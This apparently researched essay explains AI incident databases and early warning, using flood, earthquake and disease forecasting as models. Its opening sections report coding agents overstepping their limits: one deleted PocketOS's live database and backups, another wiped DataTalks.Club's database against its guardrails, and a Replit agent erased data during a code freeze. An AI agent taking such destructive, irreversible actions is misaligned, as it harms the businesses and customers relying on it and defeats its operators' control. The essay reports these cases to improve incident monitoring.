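# Databases of past AI failures and their use for early warning

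## How a record of past events becomes a warning

An AI incident database collects records of events in which artificial intelligence systems caused or nearly caused harm. Aviation, medicine and computer security have kept similar records for much longer, and the AI databases borrow openly from them. *Early warning system*, a definition from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), covers four linked elements: knowledge of the risk built on systematic data, monitoring and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. A database supplies part of the first element. The rest of the system has to turn records of past failures into a reason for someone to act at a particular time.

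### One failure and the words for it

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs rental businesses, along with the backups. An agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions, such as running commands. This one was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* it deleted the data with a single call to the company's cloud provider. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the automated catalogue run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports a 30-hour outage and lists reservations and customer records among the losses.

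That was an *incident*, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. If the provider's servers had refused the agent's command for lack of permission, the event would have been a *near miss*, one that could have caused harm but did not. The agent's ability to erase live data and backups together is a *hazard*, a condition that could plausibly lead to an incident, and it exists even when nothing goes wrong.

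Published definitions of these words differ. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for potentially harmful events. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021), the founding paper of the crowdsourced AI Incident Database, also counts situations that "very nearly caused" harm as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) does too, and uses "hazard" for the underlying condition. The refused command would therefore be a hazard in one catalogue and an incident in another, so their totals of "AI incidents" may not be comparable. Laws separate incidents from hazards in still other ways.

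Even with a clear definition, some events are hard to classify as incidents or near misses. In March 2026 another coding agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, and TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the cloud host restored the data within 24 hours. This was a mild incident if a day without the data counts as harm, but a near miss if only permanent loss does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between the two as an open question.

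A second group of terms concerns quantity and time. *Exposure* is the number of opportunities for harm, here the number of sessions in which an agent can delete customer files. *Completeness* is the share of events within a record's scope that it contains. If agents destroyed customer data 50 times in a year and a catalogue lists ten of those cases, its completeness is 20%. For AI, nobody knows the true total. *Lead time* is the time between the warning and the harm. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an alarm at the first lost file would have given less than nine seconds of lead time, while an alarm about the hazard could have given weeks.

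"Threshold" can mean two things. A *reporting threshold* is the severity or type of event that somebody must report, for example any deletion that affects more than 1,000 customers. A *warning threshold* is the level of a measured quantity at which somebody issues a warning or acts, for example five refused delete commands per 10,000 sessions. Setting the reporting threshold at serious harm limits early warning because it keeps near misses out of the record, and these are often the only signs before the harm occurs.

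### From record to action

A record of past events can be used to set a threshold for current measurements. For example, a hosting company might log every deletion by an agent and every delete command that its servers refuse. After a year, an analyst might find about two refusals per 10,000 sessions in ordinary weeks and six or more in the weeks before a customer lost data. The company could then set its warning threshold at five. If the rate reached seven after a model update, the engineer on duty could withdraw the agents' permission to delete until someone found the cause.

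Without records of near misses, an analyst has only the real losses to work from, perhaps three in a year, which is too few to reveal a pattern. Late recording causes a similar problem. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 75 self-driving-car incidents from the AI Incident Database and found a mean delay of 170 days between an event and its appearance in the record. Other kinds of failure may surface faster. But a record that runs months behind cannot provide current figures, though it can still help improve the next version of a product.

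A company that records events but not exposure, meaning how much the system is used, cannot calculate a rate. If deletions rise from four to eight while sessions rise from one million to four million, the rate of deletions per session has halved. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) points out that a raw count also depends on the harm per unit of exposure and on how readily people notice and report it. For self-driving cars, an analyst can divide by the miles that companies report to the California authorities, but most other AI systems have no comparable public figure.

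Comparing incidents with a threshold can fail because of problems with the definitions and data behind it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause. They worked less well for harms that build up from many small interactions, which the researchers attributed to the fact that triggers depend on definitions, and both depend on data that somebody holds. For example, a developer can't use a threshold for "serious psychological harm" without an agreed way to score it. Where harm goes on continuously at a low level, Gomez and colleagues recommend triggering on an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution, because triggering on its presence would set off the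 alarm permanently. Because the ten cases were hand-picked, they can show that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

Somebody then has to act on the warning. In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent made by the software company Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A public account of much the same failure therefore existed, yet the PocketOS agent was still able to delete everything. Such accounts may have prevented other deletions, which no catalogue would list. But the repetition supports Sidhu and colleagues' point that collecting incident information does not in itself reduce risk.

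The World Meteorological Organization's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* reports that disaster mortality is nearly six times lower in countries with more comprehensive warning systems than in those with limited ones. "Comprehensive" here means that all four elements of the system function. Countries with good warning systems probably also have sturdier buildings and better hospitals, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to warnings.

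### Hits, misses and false alarms

A yes-or-no warning has four possible outcomes, which Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* sets out for flood alarms. A *hit* is a warning after which harm occurs, or would have occurred if nobody had acted. A *false alarm* is a warning when no harm was coming. A *miss* is harm without a warning, and the fourth outcome is no warning and no harm. The *hit rate* is the share of harmful occasions that had a warning, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless occasions that had one.

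Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions, ten of which will end in a deleted customer database unless somebody steps in. A monitor gives each session a risk score, and a person reviews every session that scores above the warning threshold. The figures are invented. In the last two columns, each review counts as a loss of 1, and each deleted database counts as a loss of 20 in one column and 100 in the other.

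| Warning threshold | Warnings | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Total cost (loss of 20) | Total cost (loss of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| High | 12 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 112 | 512 |
| Middle | 40 | 8 | 32 | 2 | 80 | 240 |
| Low | 100 | 9 | 91 | 1 | 120 | 200 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold catches more deletions but also raises more false alarms, and the trade-off gets worse at lower settings. Moving from the high setting to the middle one catches three more deletions and adds 25 false alarms, while moving from middle to low catches only one more and adds 59. Only a better monitor can both catch more deletions and raise fewer false alarms. If losing a database is as bad as 20 false alarms, the middle setting is the best of the three, even though four in five of its warnings are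 false. A high proportion of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is badly set.

### When to act

Weather forecasters have an old rule for choosing the threshold, and Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives it in a few lines. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would avoid, and *p* the probability of the harm. Acting costs *C* whether or not the harm was coming. Waiting costs *L* if it comes and nothing if it does not, which averages out at *p* × *L*. Acting is the cheaper course when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, or, dividing both sides by *L*, when

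*p* > *C* / *L*.

If a review costs 1 and a lost database costs 20, the company should review any session whose probability of harm exceeds 5%. At a 10% risk, reviewing 100 sessions costs 100, while letting them run would lose about ten databases, a loss of 200. At a 2% risk, the reviews still cost 100, but the expected loss is only 40.

The results in the table follow the same rule. Moving from the high setting to the middle one adds 28 reviews and catches three more deletions, a rate of about 11%, so the extra reviews are worthwhile. Moving from the middle setting to the low one adds another 60 reviews but catches only one more deletion, a rate of under 2%, which is too low to justify them. If losing a database is 100 times as bad as doing a review, the threshold for acting is 1%, and the low setting becomes the best choice.

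The right threshold depends on the user as much as on the danger. Richardson cites estimates of *C*/*L* between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchard owners and of 0.125 for gritting winter roads. In one test, a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead had no value for users whose ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6. A probability forecast, which let each user set their own threshold, helped a much wider range of users. A shared AI database that issued one alarm for everybody would have the same problem as the yes-or-no forecast, because a hospital and a hobbyist stand to lose very different amounts from a deleted file.

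The rule rests on two assumptions that matter more for AI than for rain. The first is that *L* is the loss that action actually avoids. If human review stops only half the deletions, *L* falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold doubles to 10%. The second is that only the long-run average matters. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considered a hazard that strikes one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. A false alarm rate of 8% gave the lowest average loss, but a rate of 23% was best at limiting the worst total losses. Someone who could not survive one very bad month should therefore accept more false alarms than the rule allows.

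Rarity pushes the other way. Stephenson shows that warnings beat doing nothing, on average, only if

hit rate / false alarm rate > [*C* / (*L* − *C*)] × [(1 − *s*) / *s*],

where *s* is the fraction of occasions on which the harm occurs. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 20, a deletion in one session out of 100 requires a hit rate a little over five times the false alarm rate. At one session in 10,000 the ratio has to exceed 526, so a monitor that caught 80% of deletions could raise a false alarm in no more than about 1.5 of every 1,000 harmless sessions. Few monitors are that precise. The condition eases if the loss grows as the event gets rarer, which is the usual argument for watching for catastrophes at all.

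People also ignore warnings. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds a compliance rate to the calculation, which is the probability that anybody acts on a warning. If that rate is fixed at one half, the threshold for issuing a warning stays at *C*/*L* and the benefit of the system halves. If every false alarm lowers the rate a little, issuing a warning can make people less likely to act on later ones, so the threshold should be higher.

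### Three uses of a record

People who argue about AI incident databases often have different purposes in mind for them. One purpose is to stop a known failure from recurring, and a single well-described case can be enough for that. For example, an engineer who reads how an agent erased live data and backups with one call can remove that ability from the next agent. The record has to explain how the failure happened, but the number of similar cases in the database hardly matters. McGregor designed the AI Incident Database mainly for product managers and engineers who want to know what can go wrong before they release something.

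For a new kind of failure to be noticed, somebody has to report it quickly and in their own words, with enough detail for a reader to see that it fits no existing category. Reports of near misses are as useful for this as reports of incidents. Fixed categories can make new kinds of failure harder to notice. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a classification by technology drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

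Forecasting how often failures will occur, or how bad they will be, is the most demanding use of a record. It requires a figure for exposure, a definition that doesn't change, and completeness that is either high or at least steady. Even a careful catalogue can fall far short of these conditions, as Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) show in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Their registry holds 487 records of events involving AI agents, including the Replit deletion, and separates actual harm from failures that were only demonstrated. Of the 336 records where a generative system itself took the action, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. That percentage depends heavily on how many security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations the registry includes, since these account for 285 of the 487 records but only five cases of actual harm. It therefore can't be read as the chance that an agent's failure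 hurts somebody. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues offer the registry for finding past cases and for checking what safety tests leave out, and they rule out using it to estimate failure rates.

### Four views of how to record AI failures

Supporters of open catalogues want anyone to be able to submit and read public accounts of AI failures, so that developers stop repeating one another's mistakes. Supporters of confidential reporting want people who work with AI systems to describe near misses to a neutral body that protects them from punishment. A third group wants the law to require companies to report serious events. They argue that the companies with the most to report have the strongest reason to keep quiet. A fourth group wants to measure the behaviour of AI systems directly, from logs and tests, without waiting for reports.

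Researchers disagree about whether a rising count of recorded AI failures means the danger is rising, how many failures go unreported and why, and whether past failures can be used to forecast worse ones. They also disagree about what a record should contain and who should see it.

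## How floods, earthquakes and disease outbreaks are forecast from records

Hydrologists, seismologists and epidemiologists have forecast from records of past events for decades. They usually can't predict the day a river will flood or a fault will slip, but they can often estimate how frequently it will happen, and sometimes they can warn people seconds or weeks before the worst of it. They have much better records than any catalogue of AI failures, but events still catch them badly by surprise.

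### Floods

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs more than 7,500 streamgages, stations that measure the height and flow of rivers. As USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains, hydrologists start from the highest flow in each year. The simplest method is to rank these annual peaks from largest to smallest, then divide the number of years of record plus one by each peak's rank. The result is an estimate of the flood's *return period*, the average number of years between floods of at least that size. With 49 annual peaks, the largest flood has an estimated return period of 50 years and the fifth largest has a return period of ten years. The chance of such a flood in any given year is one divided by the return period, so a 100-year flood has a 1% chance every year, whatever happened the year before.

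A record of 49 peaks is too short to give the size of a 100-year flood by ranking alone. Hydrologists therefore fit a curve to the peaks and use its upper end to estimate the flood level that has a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded in any year. US federal guidance has recommended a skewed curve called the log-Pearson Type III distribution since 1967, according to USGS's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*. USGS's *100 year flood* sets a minimum of ten years of peaks and notes that a hydrologist will have more confidence in an estimate based on 30.

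Flood estimates are still rough. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the 90% range for the 100-year flood runs from 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second. That is a difference of a little over two feet in river level, which can determine whether a house floods.

People often take "100-year flood" to mean that they are safe for the next 99 years. The chance of escaping one in a single year is 0.99, so the chance of escaping for 30 years in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times. The chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage is therefore

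1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

By the same calculation, a gauge with 30 years of data has a 26% chance of having measured a 100-year flood. About three in four such gauges have not measured one, so their estimates of its size depend entirely on smaller floods and the shape of the curve fitted to them.

Floods of a given size do not arrive at regular intervals. In 98 years of data from the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year" floods ranged from 4 to 28 years. A single long or short gap therefore does not show that the risk of flooding has changed.

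The return period helps people decide where to build and whom to insure. In the 1960s, the US government chose the 1% flood for its insurance programme as a compromise between protecting the public and avoiding overly strict regulation. On the day of a storm, forecasters need to know the river's current level, and they define warning thresholds by what the water will reach. In the California Nevada River Forecast Center's *Flood Threshold Changes Flyer*, the "action" level is when the weather service or a partner has to start preparing. A minor flood causes little or no property damage, a moderate one may require some evacuations, and a major one causes extensive flooding of buildings and roads.

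Some towns attach a specific step to each level. The City of Palo Alto in California sends an emergency alert listing the affected blocks when the flow in its creek reaches 4,900 cubic feet per second, and residents should then prepare to evacuate. At 5,400 it sends a second alert, and they should consider leaving at once. This means the city has decided before the storm what each flow means and who should act.

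Return-period calculations assume that a river will continue to behave as it did in the record, which hydrologists call *stationarity*. *Flood-frequency analysis in the Midwest* (2023) defines stationarity as a constant mean, variance and skew in the annual peaks, with the record a representative sample of future floods. *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* attributes hydrologists' growing doubts about this assumption to climate change, changes in land use and shifts they have already observed in the peaks.

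Suppose a warmer climate triples the yearly chance of what used to be the 100-year flood, from 1% to 3%. The chance of at least one such flood in 30 years rises from 26% to 60%. A hydrologist with 60 years of annual peaks, only the last ten of them from the new climate, would estimate an average yearly chance of about 1.3% from the whole record. Adding older data wouldn't help, and discarding the first 50 years would remove the bias but leave only ten peaks, the bare minimum for any estimate.

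Changes to the catchment, the land that drains into the river, are harder to correct for. According to USGS, building on fields and forest raises small floods much more than large ones, because in a very large flood the soil is already saturated and nearly all the rain runs off. A hydrologist therefore can't correct for a new suburb by scaling up the whole curve. The thresholds for action are more stable, because a flow of 5,400 cubic feet per second will overtop the same bank in any climate until someone rebuilds the bank or dredges the channel.

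### Earthquakes

Large earthquakes are too rare to count in one region over a human lifetime, but small ones are common, and the numbers of small and large quakes follow a regular pattern. The Gutenberg-Richter law, which two Californian seismologists established in the 1940s, is

log10 *N* = *a* − *bM*,

where *N* is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude *M* or more, *a* describes how active the region is, and *b* describes how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. In most regions *b* is close to 1. Take a region with 1,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, so with *b* = 1 the law gives 3 = *a* − 3, and *a* is 6. At magnitude 4 or more it then gives 100 a year, at magnitude 5 or more it gives ten, and at magnitude 6 or more just one. Each step up in magnitude divides the number by ten.

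Forecasters can thus use a few years of small tremors to estimate how often quakes of a given size occur, even if nobody in the region has lived through one that large. The further that size is above the recorded magnitudes, the more the estimate depends on the exact value of *b*. Every estimate in the table starts from the same 1,000 small quakes.

| Value of *b* | Quakes a year, magnitude 6 or more | Average wait for magnitude 8 or more |
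|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 32 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 100 years |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 316 years |

A difference of 0.2 in *b* changes the expected wait for a magnitude 8 earthquake by a factor of ten. The method works because small and large earthquakes come from the same process, slip along a fault. Nuclear engineers also estimate the likelihood of rare accidents from smaller failures, but they have no comparable law for extrapolating.

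### Missing small earthquakes

Sensors miss weak tremors, particularly distant ones. Each catalogue therefore has what seismologists call a *magnitude of completeness*, the level above which it contains practically every earthquake. If a forecast also uses the incomplete records below this level, it tends to overestimate how often large earthquakes occur, because the missing small ones make large ones look relatively more common.

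Failing to record small earthquakes can make large ones look more common than they are. As a hypothetical example, the region above has 10,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 2 or more, 1,000 of magnitude 3 or more and 100 of magnitude 4 or more. Its sensors catch everything from magnitude 3 upwards but only 2,000 of the 9,000 earthquakes between 2 and 3, so the catalogue lists only 3,000 of magnitude 2 or more. An analyst who draws a line from 3,000 at magnitude 2 to 100 at magnitude 4 gets a *b* of 0.74, when the true value is 1. Extending that line to magnitude 7 gives one earthquake of that size or larger about every 20 months, roughly six times the true rate of one every ten years.

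Seismologists discard everything below magnitude 3, including the 2,000 small quakes that the sensors did record, because a smaller complete record gives a better estimate than a larger one with gaps. They also have to check whether the magnitude above which the record is complete has changed. If the region doubles its number of sensors, its catalogue will include many small earthquakes that would have gone unrecorded before, even though earthquakes are no more frequent.

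The level of completeness rises sharply just after a large earthquake, when people most want to know what is coming, because the ground is still shaking and new tremors are hard to pick out. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes this for a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul, in April 2025. Google's phone-based system estimated an aftershock two minutes later at magnitude 4.1. Three other agencies gave figures between 4.7 and 5.9, and several international catalogues omitted it. About eleven minutes after that, a magnitude 5.0 struck within seconds of a 4.5, and Google's system did not register it as a separate earthquake.

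### Hazard maps, aftershock forecasts and alerts

In *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), an interview from Harvard's earth sciences department, the seismologist Mostafa Mousavi says that nobody can currently predict when and where the next earthquake will happen or how large it will be, and that doing so may be physically impossible. A long record can support a different kind of forecast, a hazard map, which shows how much shaking to expect in each place over decades. Engineers use these maps for building codes.

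Aftershock forecasts cover days or weeks and can inform decisions such as whether rescuers should enter a cracked building. The rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock, a pattern the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori found in the 1890s. If a region has 60 aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more on the first day, it can expect about six on the tenth day. With *b* = 1, about one in 100 of those will reach magnitude 5, so the chance of a magnitude 5 aftershock on the tenth day is about 6%.

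An earthquake alert, by contrast, goes out only after the rupture has begun. The first waves to arrive, called P-waves, are fairly weak, and the slower S-waves do more of the damage. Sensors near the source detect the P-waves, and an electronic message can reach places further away before the S-waves do. The lead time is seconds, or at best a minute or two. Issuing an alert doesn't require an estimate of how often earthquakes happen, although engineers use past earthquakes to tune the alert system.

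The earthquake of 11 March 2011 off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan, was much larger than the one government seismologists had forecast, even though Japan had one of the best earthquake records in the world. Six large quakes had struck off the coast of Miyagi since 1793, on average 37 years apart, and the seismologists put the chance of another, of about magnitude 7.5, at 99% within 30 years. The 2011 earthquake was a magnitude 9, which released nearly 180 times as much energy as a 7.5. It and its tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing.

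If a fault produces a magnitude 9 earthquake once in 1,000 years on average, a 200-year record has only an 18% chance of containing one. The Gutenberg-Richter line does not exclude a magnitude 9, but every hazard map needs an upper limit because a fault has a finite size. The Japanese experts had set theirs close to the largest earthquakes they knew of. Other evidence suggested that larger ones were possible. Geologists had found sand that a tsunami in 869 had carried kilometres inland, and similar plate boundaries off Kamchatka, Chile, Alaska and Sumatra had all produced earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more since 1950. The 200-year record was accurate for what it covered, but its regularity probably made the experts overconfident.

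Short-term methods also failed to anticipate the size of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. A magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck nearby two days earlier, but aftershock statistics could not identify it as a foreshock of something far larger. On the day, Japan's meteorological agency first estimated a magnitude of 7.9 and forecast a three-metre tsunami for the coast of Iwate, where the waves reached several times that height. A very large rupture takes minutes to finish, so an early estimate covers only its beginning.

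### Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts made the same type of error twelve years later. The system uses the motion sensors in Android phones. When many stationary phones in an area shake in the pattern of an earthquake, Google's servers estimate its location and magnitude. For earthquakes above magnitude 4.5, they can send two kinds of alert. "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification for people who should expect weak shaking. "Take Action", for moderate or stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds an alarm even on a silenced phone. The estimated magnitude determines how far each alert reaches.

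At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey, and a 7.5 followed later that day. More than 55,000 people died. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports that Google's alert system first estimated the magnitude of the first quake at 4.5 and never raised its estimate above 4.9. A 7.8 earthquake releases over 20,000 times more energy than a 4.9. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that the system sent only 469 Take Action alerts, although ten million people could have received one, with up to 35 seconds of warning. About half a million people got a quieter alert, which would not have woken anyone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb.

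Google's researchers published their explanation in *Science* in July 2025, blaming limitations in the detection algorithms. According to Neowin, they extended the time the software monitors an earthquake from ten seconds to 30. They also selected phones more strictly, because some were noisy and triggered late, and stopped the Be Aware alert from making phones vibrate, because the vibration interfered with the sensors. The phones' sensors could probably have supported a better warning. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* describes a separate phone network, run through an app that people choose to install, which gave up to 58 seconds' notice of strong shaking in the same earthquake.

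When the researchers ran the 2023 data through the corrected software, the magnitude estimate reached 7.4 after 24 seconds and the system generated ten million Take Action alerts. This is encouraging, but they had revised the software with this earthquake in mind, so a better result was to be expected, and a new earthquake would be a fairer test.

In the Marmara earthquake of April 2025, according to Mousavi and colleagues, who mostly work at Google, the quieter Be Aware alerts reached 90% of the people who should have had one in time, and only about 1% of the population got one unnecessarily. The urgent Take Action alerts failed almost completely. The magnitude estimate peaked at just over 6.0 for a 6.2 earthquake, which shrank the alert zone so much that it lay mostly over the sea. About eight million people experienced shaking strong enough for a Take Action alert, but some 99% of them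 were outside the zone, and the other 1% received the alert seven to 18 seconds after the shaking had started. Most of the eight million had already received a Be Aware alert, and the earthquake struck at lunchtime. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night those notifications would largely have failed to wake people.

Average accuracy can hide this sort of failure. In *Android Earthquake Alerts*, Google engineer Stogaitis (2025) reported that the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate had fallen from 0.50 to 0.25 in three years. With *b* = 1, only one earthquake of magnitude 7.5 or more occurs for every 1,000 of magnitude 4.5 or more, so the median would hardly change even if the system got all of the largest earthquakes wrong.

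Two strong earthquakes hit Venezuela 39 seconds apart in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Heads-up of seconds in Venezuela*. Google said that it had alerted 11.4 million people, and Stogaitis told reporters that the warning area had grown as the earthquake grew, which had failed to happen with the 2023 version of the system. In the Harvard EPS interview, Mousavi points to hundreds of videos in which an alarm sounds before the shaking begins. These are good evidence that many people had a useful warning, but we can't tell from the videos how many people the system missed, because those who got no alert had nothing to film.

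The public record of the 2023 failure was slow to form. Google told the BBC that year that the system had "performed well", although the BBC's reporters had spent months in the region without finding anyone who had received a Take Action alert before the quake. Google took more than two years to issue a correction. Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the north-western United States, told the BBC that openness about performance was critical because some countries might decide that Google's system meant they did not need to build their own. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1546* (2026) covers the event. An editor created the record on 18 June 2026, 1,228 days after the earthquake. Its date field wrongly gives 3 February, although a note on the same page has the correct day.

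### Disease outbreaks

Epidemiologists compare each week's count of a disease such as influenza with counts from the same time of year in the past, rather than with one fixed threshold, because 40 cases in a week might be normal in January and alarming in July. Suppose a district recorded 20, 24, 18, 22 and 26 cases of some infection in the second week of July over the past five years. The average is 22, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the counts scatter, is about 3.2. A common rule sets the alarm threshold at the average plus two standard deviations, which is about 28 here, so a count of 29 or more would prompt an investigation.

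If the ordinary counts follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary weeks will exceed that level by chance, or a little over one week a year. That is tolerable for one disease, but an agency that watches 50 diseases this way should expect about 60 false alarms a year and needs staff to check them.

A past outbreak in the baseline can also hide a new one. If an outbreak in that week last summer had raised the 26 in the example to 60, the average would rise to 29 and the standard deviation to nearly 18, moving the alarm threshold from 28 to 64. A new outbreak of the same size would then go unnoticed. Epidemiologists deal with this by removing past outbreaks from the baseline or giving them less weight, but they can only do so if they recognised those outbreaks. Unusually quiet seasons have the opposite effect. Measures against COVID-19 almost eliminated influenza in the winter of 2020–21, so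 a baseline that included that season would have been too low for the following years.

Case counts for recent weeks are always too low at first, because patients wait before seeing a doctor, laboratories take time, and some clinics send their reports late. The usual correction, often called *nowcasting*, divides the cases reported so far by the share that has normally arrived by the same stage. For example, if half of all reports normally arrive in the week when people fall ill, 80% by the end of the next week, and all of them by the end of the week after that, the correction doubles the count for the latest week, divides the previous week's count by 0.8, and leaves earlier counts unchanged.

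| Week of illness | Cases reported so far | Share normally reported by now | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks ago | 45 | 100% | 45 |
| Last week | 40 | 80% | 50 |
| This week | 30 | 50% | 60 |

The raw figures fall from 45 to 30, while the corrected ones rise from 45 to 60. If the seasonal alarm were set at 55, an official using the raw figures would think the outbreak was fading, when the corrected figures would have prompted an investigation.

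The newest figure is the most useful but also the least certain. If only 40% of this week's reports have arrived, the final count will be 75, and if 60% have, it will be 50, which is below the alarm threshold. The correction therefore relies on reporting delays staying much the same from month to month. It also doesn't account for patients who never see a doctor. The estimate of 60 includes only cases that will eventually be recorded, and the number of sick people may be many times higher.

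Delays in the AI Incident Database vary widely. Abraham and colleagues' average for self-driving cars is 170 days, while the delay for the earthquake alerts was 1,228 days. The delay depends partly on what the editors happen to be researching. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo led him to work backwards through local news and add older cases in a batch. This makes the catalogue more complete, but it also makes last year's delays a poor guide to how many of this year's incidents are still to be added. Dividing the current count by the share usually recorded by this point would therefore give an estimate that looks more precise than it is.

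When health officials know the size of a population, they can agree in advance on how to respond to a given rate of cases. For districts of 30,000 to 100,000 people in the African meningitis belt, the World Health Organization recommends closer investigation at three suspected cases per 100,000 people in a week and mass vaccination at ten. Drug regulators also look for unusual numbers of side effects in doctors' reports, but they often can't calculate a rate because they don't know how many patients took the drug.

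### Four tests for any other record

These forecasts worked where four conditions held, and each condition gives a test for records of other kinds of failure.

The process behind the events has to be stable, or change slowly enough for analysts to keep up. One way to check this is to make a forecast from the older half of the record and compare it with the newer half. A river will often pass this check, but a software product whose maker replaces the underlying model every few months may well fail, because the older half describes a system that no longer exists. The Miyagi earthquakes had been regular for two centuries, but even so, the check could not have revealed events that typically happen less than once in that time.

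Forecasters also need to know how complete the record is, though it doesn't have to include every event. Seismologists' records are incomplete, but they can identify the magnitude above which they miss almost nothing, and they can tell when that level changes. The keepers of another record need to identify a similar level of severity and support it with evidence from an independent source. This is difficult when events are recorded because a journalist or an editor took an interest, since the record may omit a severe event in a neglected place but include a trivial one elsewhere.

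The third test is whether an analyst can divide the count of events by the exposure. Hydrologists and seismologists need only count years to measure exposure, because the river and the fault are always there. Epidemiologists need a census. Use of an AI product might double in six months, so somebody has to measure it, and the company that holds the figures has to release them.

Finally, the people involved have to agree beforehand what a named person or system will do when the number crosses the threshold. Palo Alto's flood alerts meet this requirement. Google's earthquake alerts also met it in 2023, when no official had to approve a message and the software responded as designed to an estimated magnitude of 4.9. An automatic response is only as good as the measurement that triggers it, so its owners have to check that measurement on the extreme events the alarm is meant for, even if they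 have only a handful.

A forecast of how often something will happen over the next 30 years has to pass the first three tests. A warning based on a current reading needs less, as long as the reading is accurate and people know what harm tends to follow it. A company with a three-month-old coding agent has no basis for estimating a return period for lost databases, but it could still act on a sudden rise in refused delete commands.

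## The case for open public catalogues of AI failures

A company can log every delete command its own coding agent attempts, but it can't see other companies' logs. McGregor built the AI Incident Database (AIID) because AI developers had no collective memory of their failures and so kept repeating one another's mistakes. A few researchers and lawyers kept lists on Google Docs and GitHub, but anyone checking a product against them had to go through them link by link.

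McGregor took two older records as models. US aviation authorities keep a searchable database of accidents and less serious events, such as a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. Computer security specialists have the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number so that people in any industry can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The list had 141,076 entries by the end of 2020.

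A similar record for AI would help people who are about to release a product. Suppose a social network plans to add automatic translation. A risk officer who searches the AIID for "translate" will find the case of a user who was arrested after his "good morning" post was mistranslated as "attack them". The officer can't make the software perfect but can add a label saying that the translation is automatic. McGregor also expected the entries to help in arguments within companies, because a manager who has read about a harm can no longer claim that nobody foresaw it.

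An open catalogue needs no law and no company's consent. Volunteers work from public news articles, court filings and research papers, so they can start at once, and a company can't keep a failure out of the record by declining to report it. When the OECD launched its own monitor, it argued that somebody needs to run a central collection with a shared method, because some countries may require companies to report incidents while others make reporting voluntary.

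Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and McGregor gives shared accident records part of the credit. The comparison with AI is weakened by a difference in the records: aviation's contain flight data and the findings of expert investigators, while an AI catalogue mostly contains journalists' accounts. McGregor could point to collaboration requests from accounting firms, law firms and academics as early signs of success. These requests showed that people wanted such a database, but not that it prevented any failures.

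### From a news article to an incident

The AIID opened to the public in November 2020, with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, an organisation that technology companies fund and govern jointly with non-profit groups. Anyone can submit a link to a published report through an online form, and software checks whether the database already has it. By May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each, and the other 934 came from an unknown number of anonymous contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to search the foreign press. The catalogue's contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people reads.

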